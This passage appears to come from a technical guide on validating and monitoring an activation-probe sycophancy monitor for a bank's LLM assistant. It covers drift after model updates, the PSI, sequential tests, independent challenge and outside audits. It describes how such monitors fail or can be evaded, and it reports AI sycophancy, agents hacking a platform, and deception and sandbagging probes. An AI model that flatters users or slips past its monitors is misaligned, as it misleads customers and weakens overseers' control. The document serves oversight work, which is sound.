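Staff then read 999 replies a month, of which 80% are sycophantic. The monitor alone would have to flag 5,750 replies to catch as many sycophantic ones. The judge alone would catch 900, but with 1,980 false alarms. For this bank, the cascade's main benefit is saving staff time, since running the judge on every reply would be cheap.

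This calculation assumes that the judge is no more likely to make a mistake on replies the monitor has flagged than on other replies, which is probably too optimistic. An apologetic but correct reply could easily mislead both the monitor and the judge. If the judge wrongly kept 10% of the acceptable replies instead of 2%, there would be 990 false alarms and precision would fall to 45%. The validator should therefore measure the judge's errors on replies the monitor has flagged rather than on ordinary traffic.

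## Ongoing monitoring: detecting drift and deciding when to revalidate

The validator's results apply only to the version of the assistant and the months of traffic tested. Under ongoing monitoring in SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that changes in "products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance, or market conditions" could affect a model's performance. If performance deteriorates, the bank can adjust the model, rebuild it, or apply an overlay, which is a manual correction to the model's output. The choice depends on the bank's own policy.

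Most of the changes on that list happen in the bank's business or its market, but an activation monitor can also fail while the business stays the same. The cause can be a change in what customers write, the language model's weights, the software and hardware that run the model, or the bank's definition of sycophancy. These changes need different checks because a new model version can break the monitor suddenly, while a new definition can make its results wrong even if the activations stay the same.

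### Changes in what customers write

New topics and phrasings change the activations. If this shifts every score by a similar amount, the threshold will be wrong even if the monitor still ranks replies fairly well.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) trained a sycophancy probe on conversations that start with the user suggesting a wrong answer, then applied it unchanged to other conversations. The results are averages for two small open models, on replies the researchers supplied.

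| Conversations | Accuracy at the old threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, same wording | 99.4% | 1.000 |
| Close paraphrases | 99.5% | 1.000 |
| User objects after the model has answered | 50.8% | 0.786 |
| User gives an argument for the wrong answer | 51.8% | 0.752 |

Accuracy near 50% with an AUROC this far above 0.5 suggests that nearly all the scores fell on one side of the old threshold. A monitor in that state flags either almost everything or almost nothing, and a manager could easily mistake a lack of alerts for evidence that the model is behaving well.

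The bank's developers trained their monitor on objections that follow an answer, so it should handle those, but it might fail if customers began to argue their case at length. Moving the threshold would be the easiest response, but it probably wouldn't be enough. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.79 catches only about 11% of sycophantic replies at a 1% false positive rate. The developers would have to retrain the monitor with examples of these longer arguments.

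Changes in customers' habits can also affect how often the assistant gives in. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that four frontier models adopted a wrong answer far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible-seeming source than when it presented the answer as the user's own belief. A bank whose customers start quoting comparison sites or other chatbots may therefore find that the assistant withdraws more warnings.

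### Changes in the model's weights

Credit models usually deteriorate gradually, as the economy and the mix of applicants change, while inputs such as income keep their meaning. Training determines what a probe's input activations represent, so retraining the monitored model can change their meaning.

The six replies used earlier to compare classifiers illustrate how retraining a model can break a monitor without changing the model's replies. The first activation tracked sycophancy, the second tracked length, and the logistic probe gave them weights of 2 and 0. Suppose retraining swaps the two activations and changes the later layers to match, so the model writes the same replies as before. The monitor now tracks length instead of sycophancy. The score of reply A, which is sycophantic and short, falls from 0.73 to 0.05, and the score of reply F, which is acceptable and long, rises from 0.27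 to 0.95.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between two separately trained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per token. In their main tests, the probes did no better than guessing. A bank that switches to a different model family should therefore assume it needs a new probe.

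Suppliers more often update a model they already have. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes on two small open models after 12 kinds of update. Some used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of trained weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a model compressed to 4 bits.

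| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost 0.05 or more | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The loss varied with what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal data lost 0.05 or more, compared with 8% of the probes for requests a model should refuse. None of the probes targeted sycophancy. In a smaller check, probes on the model's replies lost more than probes on the prompt (0.082 against 0.030), so a monitor that scores replies may degrade more.

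AUROC also understated the practical loss. For Duan's high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but the median share of cases they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by nearly 12 percentage points.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports much better results after heavier training. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have had no training as assistants. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from the same base model. The reasoning model had been trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

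Simple geometry explains part of this. If rotation by an angle θ were the only cause of loss, and the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the probe would keep this much of the distance between the two groups:

share kept = cos θ

At 30 degrees, that is 87%. The bank's example monitor catches 560 sycophantic replies a month at a 1% false positive rate. After this drift it would catch about 430, even with its threshold reset by the developers. Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% on the reasoning models, somewhat better than the formula predicts.

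It is hard to say why the two studies differ so much. The type of trait could be the reason, since Duan's most stable probes were those on a set of prompts called XSTest, but ordinary probes trained on the same set lost between 0.05 and 0.10 of AUROC when Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models on refusals. The bank can't predict from the description of an update whether its monitor will still work, so it has to test the monitor after each one.

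A probe's threshold may stop working well when the model changes, even if the probe still ranks prompts correctly. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

Evidence is mixed on whether sycophancy directions last. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which persona directions from early in training, including one for sycophancy, could still steer the finished model. It also cites a finding that models rarely give up a correct answer when merely challenged until the later training that turns them into assistants. The behaviour this bank cares about may therefore depend on the stage of training that suppliers are most likely to revise.

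A new version can also change how sycophantic the assistant is. In one comparison by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21%. A less sycophantic assistant would lower the monitor's precision, even if the probe worked as well as before.

### Repairing a probe after an update

When a probe stops working after a model update, the updated model usually still encodes the information the probe used. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance.

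Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The developers run the same texts through the old and new models, and fit a matrix A that maps the new activations back onto the old ones. The original probe then scores the mapped activations:

score = w · (A × new activations) + b

This repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan's standard was fairly lenient. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of what it had lost or reached an AUROC of 0.70, although many did much better. The bank would need to run both versions at once, so the repair depends on how much warning the supplier gives.

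Bakker and Louizos instead tried to make probes less dependent on one model. They describe each text by its angle to a few hundred fixed example texts, called anchors:

angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖))

Here u and v are the activations for the new text and for one anchor. The probe uses the list of angles instead of the activations. After the refusal fine-tuning, these probes lost at most about 0.04 of AUROC, less than half the loss of the worst ordinary probes. They were less reliable across model families. In a test on unsafe replies, AUROC averaged 0.86 on models from the original group but only 0.58 on GPT-OSS-20B. Anchors might let the bank retrain less often, but it would still need to test.

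### Training a model to be less sycophantic

A supplier may try to fix sycophancy by penalising it in training. A student experiment at Stanford suggests that a monitor and an LLM judge can then give conflicting results on whether the penalty worked.

The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn a higher reward more likely. The training set had 1,000 multiple-choice prompts in which the user states a wrong answer. One reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Another also subtracted a penalty based on an LLM judge's 0-to-100 rating of how far the reply deferred to the user. The student compared each trained model with the original on 200 new prompts, using the judge and a persona vector for sycophancy.

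In two runs with the penalty, the judge's rating fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points, but the persona-vector score rose by 0.29 and 0.22. With only the reward for correct answers, the rating fell by 3.0 points and the persona-vector score barely changed.

When the original model processed the new replies, its activations gave nearly the same increase, so the increase came from the wording of the replies rather than a stale probe direction. The effect was small, at about a tenth of the score's normal spread, and the experiment covered only one model, one trait and one task. Without human labels, we can't tell whether the judge or the persona vector was more accurate.

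A score used as a training target can stop tracking the behaviour it is supposed to measure. If the supplier announces a less sycophantic version of the model, the bank should have people label a new sample of replies before it relies on either score.

### Changes in software and hardware

The same model can produce slightly different activations for the same text, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. For example, if each result is rounded to three significant figures, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each step rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A server that processes several customers' requests together may add in a different order when the batch size changes.

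Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much batch size and number format affect probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The batch sizes were 4, 8 and 16, and the formats were 32-bit, float16 and bfloat16. The last two are both 16-bit, but bfloat16 rounds more coarsely. Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews or spam, across four layers and four positions in the text. Each probe was trained in one configuration and tested in the others.

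The table shows how often a probe's verdict on the same example changed between two configurations.

| Token the probe used | All examples | Same words in both runs | Different words | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 |
| 5th token of the reply | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 |
| 10th | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 |
| 20th | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 |

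Probe accuracy on the prompt, where both runs process the same text, never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons. Larger shifts came during the reply, because a tiny difference can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size made the two runs diverge by the 20th token in 25% of cases, compared with 3.6% in float16. In the 32-bit format this never happened, and none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

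Most of these changes did not show up in accuracy because they were split almost equally between the two directions. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0005, so the affected examples were mostly close to the threshold.

Khatri had to exclude one configuration, Gemma-3-4B in float16, because it produced numbers too large for the format, which left 80% of the stored activations invalid. In most programming languages, comparing an invalid number with a threshold gives "false", so a live monitor would let any reply with an invalid score through without an alarm. The bank's software should treat an invalid score as a fault and hold the reply.

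The tests used small models, small batches and fairly easy tasks, and most ran on one type of chip. Khatri expects safety probes with low false positive rates to be more sensitive to rounding. Still, rounding seems a minor problem for a monitor that scores the reply a customer receives. If 0.15% of verdicts changed, that would affect 150 out of 100,000 replies a month. Rounding matters more for testing, because an engineer who asks the assistant to answer an old question again may get different words, and so a different score, from an unchanged monitor. Engineers should therefore run the saved text of old replies through the model, and report how many individual verdicts changed as well as the accuracy.

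### Changes in what counts as sycophantic

If the bank changes its definition of the trait, the activations and scores stay the same. Only the correct labels change, so no statistic based on scores alone can detect the problem.

The bank might decide, for instance, that "your branch manager told me there's no charge" counts as new evidence. Some replies that raters used to label sycophantic would then be acceptable, but the monitor would still flag them. Changes to product terms can have a similar effect. If the bank abolishes early-repayment charges on older mortgages, a reply agreeing that an older mortgage has no such charge becomes correct.

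Raters can also change their standards without any decision by the bank. To check for this, the validator can give them 200 old replies every six months, mixed in with new ones and without the original labels. If kappa between the old and new labels falls below 0.7, the bank should settle the definition before attributing apparent drift to the monitor.

### The population stability index

Gallagher and Kisiala, in *Model Risk Management for LLMs*, a poster from the consultancy True North Partners, recommend tracking drift in a language model's inputs and outputs and also at a conceptual level, with automatic flags when a measure passes a threshold. For scores, many banks would start with the population stability index, which credit teams already use:

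PSI = Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

The bank divides the scores into groups. For group i, eᵢ is the share of scores expected from validation and aᵢ is the actual share now. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 customarily means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change.

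These cut-offs are far too forgiving for rare alarms. The earlier monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate flags 5.75% of replies. Suppose this rises to 8%, which adds 2,250 flags and more than 37 hours of reading a month. With two groups, flagged and unflagged:

- Flagged: (0.08 − 0.0575) × ln(0.08/0.0575) = 0.0074
- Unflagged: (0.92 − 0.9425) × ln(0.92/0.9425) = 0.0005
- PSI = 0.008

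That is less than a tenth of the first cut-off. The alarm rate would have to reach about 15% before the PSI passed 0.1. If the alarm rate fell from 5.75% to 1%, which might mean that the monitor had almost stopped working, the PSI would still be only 0.085. Splitting the scores into ten equal groups doesn't help, because a rise from 5.75% to 8% mainly affects the top group and gives a PSI of about 0.005.

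*A critical review* describes a better approach, which bases the cut-off on the number of observations and groups. With 100,000 replies in each period and two groups, a PSI above roughly 0.00008 is unlikely to arise by chance, so 0.008 is about a hundred times the cut-off. But with this much data, changes too small to matter will also exceed the cut-off. It is simpler to plot the alarm rate and investigate if it moves by more than the bank can tolerate, say a fifth of its usual value.

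No version of the PSI measures whether the monitor's flags are correct. If sensitivity halved to 40% and the false positive rate rose to 5.4%, the monitor would still flag 5,750 replies, so the PSI would be zero even though 400 more sycophantic replies would reach customers each month.

### Replays, relabelled samples and sequential tests

The best check on the model and its software is a fixed test set that the bank replays every day. It could hold 1,000 saved conversations, including the crossed mortgage conversations from the validation. Since the text never changes, any sizeable change in the scores must come from the weights, the software or the hardware. Khatri's results suggest that rounding alone might change one to three verdicts in 1,000, so more than five changed verdicts would be a reasonable trigger. A daily replay would need only a few hours a month on one data-centre chip,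 and it can also reveal an update that the supplier did not mention.

A replay can't detect new customer behaviour, and it can detect the effect of a new definition only if someone relabels the set. To catch these changes, raters have to label recent replies, using the stratified samples described under outcomes analysis. This is the only check that measures missed replies directly, but it is slow and expensive, so the bank can probably do it monthly at most.

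Between those samples, the bank can use the flags that staff review anyway. A simple test every day at the usual 5% level would give about 18 false signals a year. A sequential test avoids this by adding up the evidence as it arrives. Suppose precision was 36% at validation and the bank wants to know if it has fallen to 25%. The total starts at zero each month and changes with every flag that staff review:

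- False alarm: add ln(0.75/0.64) = 0.16
- Correct flag: add ln(0.25/0.36) = −0.36

The test gives a signal if the total reaches ln(100), or about 4.6. If precision is still 36% and the flags are independent, the chance of a signal in any given month is at most 1%. If precision has been 25% since the start of the month, a signal takes about 170 flags on average, or a little over three days at 1,550 flags a month.

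Precision would also fall to 25% if the monitor were unchanged but the share of sycophantic replies fell from 1% to 0.6%. A sequential test can't distinguish a worse monitor from a better assistant, so the bank needs a random sample to tell which it has.

### When to recalibrate, retrain or suspend

Recalibrating the monitor means choosing a new threshold from recent replies, which is enough if the monitor still ranks replies well. Retraining it produces new weights, so the validator has to repeat the main tests. Suspending it means the bank stops relying on the alarms and staff go back to reading 10,000 random replies a month.

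When the assistant is updated to a new version, the bank should normally suspend the monitor until the tests are complete. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say validation generally comes before a model's first use, and an old probe applied to a new version of the assistant is close to being a new model. They also accept that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validating it, in which case it can limit the model's use or watch it more closely. For example, if the supplier has to install a security fix within a day, the bank could keep the monitor running while staff also read the random sample.

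The limits in the table are again judgements for the example bank.

| Event | Check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or any fine-tuning | Replay the test set; label new replies from the updated assistant | Suspend until both are complete; recalibrate if AUROC is within 0.02 of its validated value, otherwise retrain |
| Quantisation or a new number format | Replay the test set | No action if five or fewer verdicts in 1,000 change; otherwise treat as a new model version |
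| New serving software, chips or batch settings | Replay the test set; look for invalid scores | As for quantisation; suspend at once if any score is invalid |
| Replay results change without an announced update | Ask the supplier what changed | Suspend until the cause is known |
| New system prompt, product or type of customer | Label replies from the affected conversations | Recalibrate if the ranking holds; retrain if AUROC on new crossed conversations is below 0.80 |
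| Alarm rate moves by more than a fifth | Replay the test set; label samples of flagged and unflagged replies | Recalibrate if only the false positive rate has changed; retrain if the monitor misses more replies |
| Sequential test gives a signal | Label a random sample | No action if the assistant has become less sycophantic; otherwise recalibrate or retrain |
| Supplier trains the model against sycophancy | Have people label new replies, without relying on an LLM judge | Suspend until the monitor passes on the new labels |
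| New definition or product terms | Relabel the test set and a sample of the training examples | Retrain if more than 5% of labels change |
| Raters' kappa falls below 0.7 | Review the replies they disagree about | Suspend if the bank can't settle the definition within a month |
| A year without any of these events | Repeat the outcomes analysis | Recalibrate or retrain if results fall outside the bank's limits |

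## Independent challenge by people who did not build the monitor

All the tests above depend on someone able to run them and willing to report bad results. Under SR 26-2, effective challenge applies from a model's development through ongoing monitoring. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say the people who carry it out need appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change." A large bank can probably meet the first two conditions for an activation monitor, but the third is harder to meet when an outside supplier provides the assistant.

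### Expertise, independence and standing

Anyone who validates credit models should be able to check the statistics, since the bank's monitor is a logistic regression. Mistakes are more likely in how the developers collected the activations. A reviewer who has never collected activations might not think to ask whether the developers removed the formatting markers, or whether they ran the model at the same numerical precision as the live assistant. Someone also has to know the mortgage terms well enough to judge whether the assistant was right to concede a point. Few people know both subjects, so the bank will probably need a team of two or three.

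AI agents might eventually supply some of the expertise. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes comparing them with the automated checks a bank would run anyway. In a trial on an artificial credit scorecard, those checks exposed three of five planted faults. A script that only repeated their findings therefore scored three out of five without discovering anything. Ahmadi Achachlouei hasn't yet tested a real agent. A bank that tries one should give it credit only for faults that the standard checks missed, and should also plant some harmless oddities to see whether the agent reports them as faults.

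The agencies warn about conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. Hiring outsiders doesn't always solve this, because the firms that know most about activation monitors may also sell them. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* advertises monitors that run while a customer's model is in use. Independent evaluators can also depend on the company they are examining. The evaluator METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and used $400,000 worth of tokens on credits that OpenAI paid for, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). California has passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028, but for now a bank has to judge a reviewer's independence itself.

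The agencies expect a bank to oversee any outside reviewers it hires. Internal audit generally checks that the validation was rigorous rather than repeating it.

The bank can fairly easily give the validator standing internally, including the power to block the monitor's launch. But the validator can't make a supplier retrain its model or hand over activations, so its only option may be to refuse to let the bank rely on the monitor. The bank should confirm in writing, before the review starts, that the validator has the power to refuse. It should also negotiate access and notice of updates before signing the supplier's contract, while it still has some leverage.

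### Access to the model

Lack of access to activations is likely to be the main practical obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to model internals as "highly limited", and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that external researchers often see only inputs and outputs. A bank that deploys another company's model has somewhat more access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives this kind of deployer as its typical example of grey-box access, because it has the logs and system prompts but not the model's weights. A challenger could use these records to review what the assistant told customers, but not to rebuild a probe.

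Independent challenge is easiest when the bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because the challenger can then reproduce everything in the design record, from the activations to the alarms.

If the supplier of a closed model provides only a score, the challenger can reproduce the monitor's performance figures but can't rebuild the monitor itself. The bank can submit the crossed mortgage conversations and compare the scores with its own labels, but it can't retrain the probe or even confirm that the score comes from activations rather than an LLM judge. If the supplier scores only replies the assistant has just written, and not saved text, the challenger also can't replay a fixed test set.

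In their section on vendor products, the agencies describe sound practice as understanding the product's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, then using outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring to check that it remains accurate and fit for purpose. The bank should also document and justify any customisation, presumably including its choice of threshold. A bank that receives only a score can do the outcomes analysis in full, but it has to take much of the conceptual soundness on trust.

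Suppliers do have reasons to withhold more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish seeing a safety filter's responses from inspecting and testing the filter directly. They warn that access to internals can help outsiders reverse-engineer a model, and that details of a filter's weaknesses can help people evade it. Evasion is a lesser concern for sycophancy, because customers gain little by tricking an assistant into giving them wrong information about their mortgages.

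Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting the model by providing access through an interface that keeps its weights on the developer's servers. The bank's supplier could similarly run the challenger's training code and return the finished probe with its scores. The contract should specify how long this access will last. According to AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, Goodfire deprecated the public interface to its interpretability features in February 2026. A challenger who relied on a service like that might be unable to repeat last year's tests.

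If the supplier gives no access to internals, the bank can't monitor the assistant's activations. It could instead run the conversations through an open model and probe that model's activations. *AgentDecept* (2026) did this with conversations from Google's Gemini, using GLM-4.7-Flash as the open model. A probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, but caught only 56.8% of cases at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%.

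A challenger could reproduce every part of such a substitute, but its activations come from one model reading text that another wrote. They can't reveal anything the writing model computed but didn't express. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes cases where this matters, such as a model that abandons the answer it believes after receiving a hint. Nobody can identify these cases from the transcript alone. The bank's definition mostly avoids the problem, because raters can check a reply against the product terms. Oldfield and colleagues found only a modest advantage from a model's original activations, so the bank might not lose much by using a substitute.

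### The challenge exercise

The challenger should first set the pass marks and give a copy to someone outside the project, such as internal audit. Otherwise, a result of 0.76 may start to look acceptable even though the agreed pass mark was 0.80.

The plan should also state how many independent cases the test will include. Ahmadi Achachlouei recommends counting variants of one scenario as a cluster. If the challenger writes 12 scenarios in ten wordings each and the monitor catches all 120 sycophantic replies, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22%. If all 120 cases were independent, the upper limit would be 2.5%.

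The second step is to rebuild the monitor from its documentation, preferably with new code. An engineer who reuses the developers' function for removing formatting markers will copy any bug in it, and the two monitors will still agree. Errors in the test software can also easily go unnoticed. Three early versions of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test software passed all their checks (15, 41 and 62 respectively) despite containing nine defects in total. In one version, the program that compared two implementations never ran the second, so every comparison passed. The challenger should therefore introduce a deliberate error, such as a changed weight, and check that the comparison detects it.

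Next, the challenger retrains the monitor with new random seeds and new data. The seed matters little for a logistic regression, except in how it divides the data, so changing the training examples is more informative. Suppose 20 retrained monitors average 0.79 AUROC on the crossed conversations, while the original scores 0.84. The developers may well have had a lucky set of training examples, and the next retraining could easily fall below the 0.80 pass mark.

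*The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting the results of one unchanged direction alongside those of retrained probes. If a retrained monitor behaves differently after a model update, the original monitor's scores can help show whether the cause is the new training data or the new model.

The fourth step is to write fresh test cases without seeing the developers' examples. *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* independently tested probes on five small models. The probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 AUROC on new examples from the dataset used to train them, but 0.468 on other datasets, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-playing scored 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so they ranked most examples the wrong way round. The post cautions that these results don't disprove better ones on a larger model.

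The bank's challenger should write cases from the written definition alone, and can therefore leave out flattery.

Finally, someone who hasn't seen the monitor's design builds a rival monitor, using any method, within a fixed time such as two weeks. If the rival does as well, the bank can use the simpler one. If the rival catches replies that the original misses, those replies may reveal a weakness that nobody thought to test for.

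| Step | Open model run by the bank | Closed model with a supplier's score | Closed model without internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix pass marks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rebuild the monitor | Yes | No | Only a substitute that reads an open model |
| Retrain with new seeds and data | Yes | Only if the supplier runs the code | Only the substitute |
| Write and score fresh test cases | Yes | Yes, though crossed cases need scores for saved text | Yes, with the substitute or a text-based monitor |
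| Fit a rival | Any kind | Text-based, or a probe on an open model | Text-based, or a probe on an open model |

A challenger without access to the model's activations can still set pass marks, write new test cases and build a competing text-based monitor. These are enough to reject a bad monitor. But it is harder to tell whether a good result was luck without rebuilding and retraining the monitor.

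### Five findings that passed the usual checks

A challenger can repeat the developers' checks perfectly and still approve a worthless result. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this by withdrawing five of its own findings. The paper studies a small network that predicts share returns, not a language model. The network uses a design called Mamba, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, with a gate controlling how much each step changes that summary. The training data covered about 21 years and 50 large US companies.

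An earlier version of the paper used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the network, and reported that these features distinguished rising, falling and sideways markets. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was a perfect 1.00. The other four findings built on this result.

| Original finding | Result under the new controls |
|---|---|
| The features identify market conditions perfectly | F1 of 0.398, against 0.435 for a logistic regression on the raw inputs |
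| Layers specialise, for instance in detecting crises | The gate differs by about 1% between market conditions, and no layer stands out |
| Certain features specifically process falling markets | Removing features chosen without the labels has large effects in all market conditions |
| Features become more specific in later layers | Nearly all features respond to several market conditions, in every layer |
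| Mamba has 67% more relevant features than a transformer, the usual design for language models | The autoencoders had different input sizes; a matched comparison gives 115 features against 20, but neither network can identify market conditions |

Information about the labels had leaked into the network, which made the test too easy. The labels came from a statistical model of four market measures, and three of the network's 33 inputs overlapped with those measures. Roy and colleagues had also trained the network to predict the labels as a secondary task. The overlap and the secondary task together produced the perfect score, while either alone gave an F1 of no more than about 0.40.

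For the new tests, Roy and colleagues removed the three inputs and the secondary task, and used the companies that belonged to the index at each date. On labels that didn't depend on the inputs, the features had an F1 of 0.343, compared with 0.315 for random features. Features from an untrained network scored 0.364 on the original labels, close to the trained network's 0.398. A few features tracked an independent index of financial stress, the one modest result that held up.

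The original findings had passed random-label tests, temporal holdouts and bootstrap intervals, but none of these checks could have exposed the leak. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the leaked information, so the score falls just as it would for a sound model. A temporal holdout tests the model on a later period, but the leak was present in every period. A bootstrap recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data to measure the effect of chance, and this error wasn't due to chance.

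The network couldn't predict returns on new data, so it may never have contained much market knowledge to find. The study therefore gives little evidence of how well probes work on language models, but the same reasoning applies to the bank's monitor. The monitor could still pass all three checks if it had learned to recognise an instruction to please the customer and the developers had used that instruction to produce the test examples too.

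A challenger who only repeats the usual checks on the developers' data would therefore add very little. The challenger needs some examples produced in a different way, such as real replies labelled by people, and has to find out how the developers produced every label. The challenger should also ask whether the supplier trained the assistant to predict or avoid similar labels, because that training could act like the secondary task. With an open model, the challenger can train the same probe on a copy with random weights. If that probe does nearly as well as the original, the monitor is probably using little that the language model learned in training.

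### Proposals for auditable interpretability

The bank's challenger has no agreed standard for this work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lack of one keeps interpretability research out of high-stakes uses. It describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of how a network performs the same task. A third paper later found both partly right, but the first two had used methods too different to compare. A bank that read only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to doubt its explanation.

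One proposal is an online platform where researchers would keep reviewing work after publication and post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit in a paper. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and anyone could propose changes to them. A third component would trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions behind it, possibly with the help of AI agents. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would warn people who followed the claim.

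In their hypothetical example, auditors check a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. They reproduce the main results with new seeds and equivalent prompts, and the study appears sound. Then they notice that it measured only the probability of the word "urgent". When they compare "urgent" with a non-urgent alternative, several supposedly important parts of the model have no effect or the opposite effect. As with the Mamba network, the results are reproducible but don't support the conclusion.

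Lan and colleagues respond to five objections to setting standards. To the argument that practical success is enough, they reply that somebody still has to define success and check that the tests resemble real use. Critics might also say that standards would restrict researchers or be too hard to define, so Lan and colleagues propose minimal guidelines that the community could drop if they proved arbitrary. They answer the objection that the field is too young by saying that early drafts would bring disagreements into the open, and the objection that it changes too fast by saying that basic methods such as steering will probably last.

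These are reasonable answers, but the platform would be of limited use to a bank. Volunteers can't review a monitor trained on confidential conversations, and they have no authority to make the bank change it. Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Martian, acknowledge that the platform doesn't yet have the active users it needs. The guidelines could still give a validator a useful starting list. One guideline covers leakage, but mainly test material getting into training, so an auditor who followed it literally might have missed the problem in the Mamba study.

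Software can also make audits more consistent. *Probing is not enough* presents SIEVE, a tool that takes the results of a probe experiment and returns verdicts from a fixed list. One verdict means that simple text statistics did as well as the probe, and another means that the experiment was too incomplete to judge. The post raises the concern that SIEVE tests the probe closely but assumes that its own components are reliable, a problem much like the one Ahmadi Achachlouei had.

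### Outside audits of deployed probes

No third party appears to have published an audit of an activation probe in live use. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems in which probes do the first screening. The main published evaluations, *Constitutional Classifiers++* and the paper by Kramár and colleagues, come from the companies' own researchers. They are detailed and report some unflattering results, but a bank validator would class them as developers' evidence.

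The nearest thing to an outside audit is a programme at OpenAI. The company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

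Access also quickly became a problem in OpenAI's safety pilot with Apollo. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project, possibly so far that Apollo couldn't tell whether the safeguards would detect a model acting against its users. OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that OpenAI's chief executive had promised them the same access as employees.

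Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that leading AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, so more audits should follow. A bank could ask its supplier for the results. But even a favourable audit of the supplier's safeguards would probably not test whether a sycophancy monitor can recognise when a model wrongly withdraws a warning about a mortgage charge, so the bank would still need its own challenger to test that.

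## Deciding whether the monitor can count as a control

Even if the monitor passes every test and an independent challenger agrees with the results, it helps customers only if a person or other software acts on its alarms in time.

At its current threshold, with a false positive rate of about 1%, the bank's monitor would flag roughly 560 of the month's 1,000 sycophantic replies. Suppose the bank holds flagged replies for staff to review but releases any that nobody has read within ten minutes, and nobody reviews replies at weekends. If customers write equally often every day of the week, about 160 of the 560 are released unread. If staff recognise nine in ten of the other 400 as sycophantic, they stop 360, so the control as a whole stops about 36% of sycophantic replies, compared with the 56% that the monitor flags.

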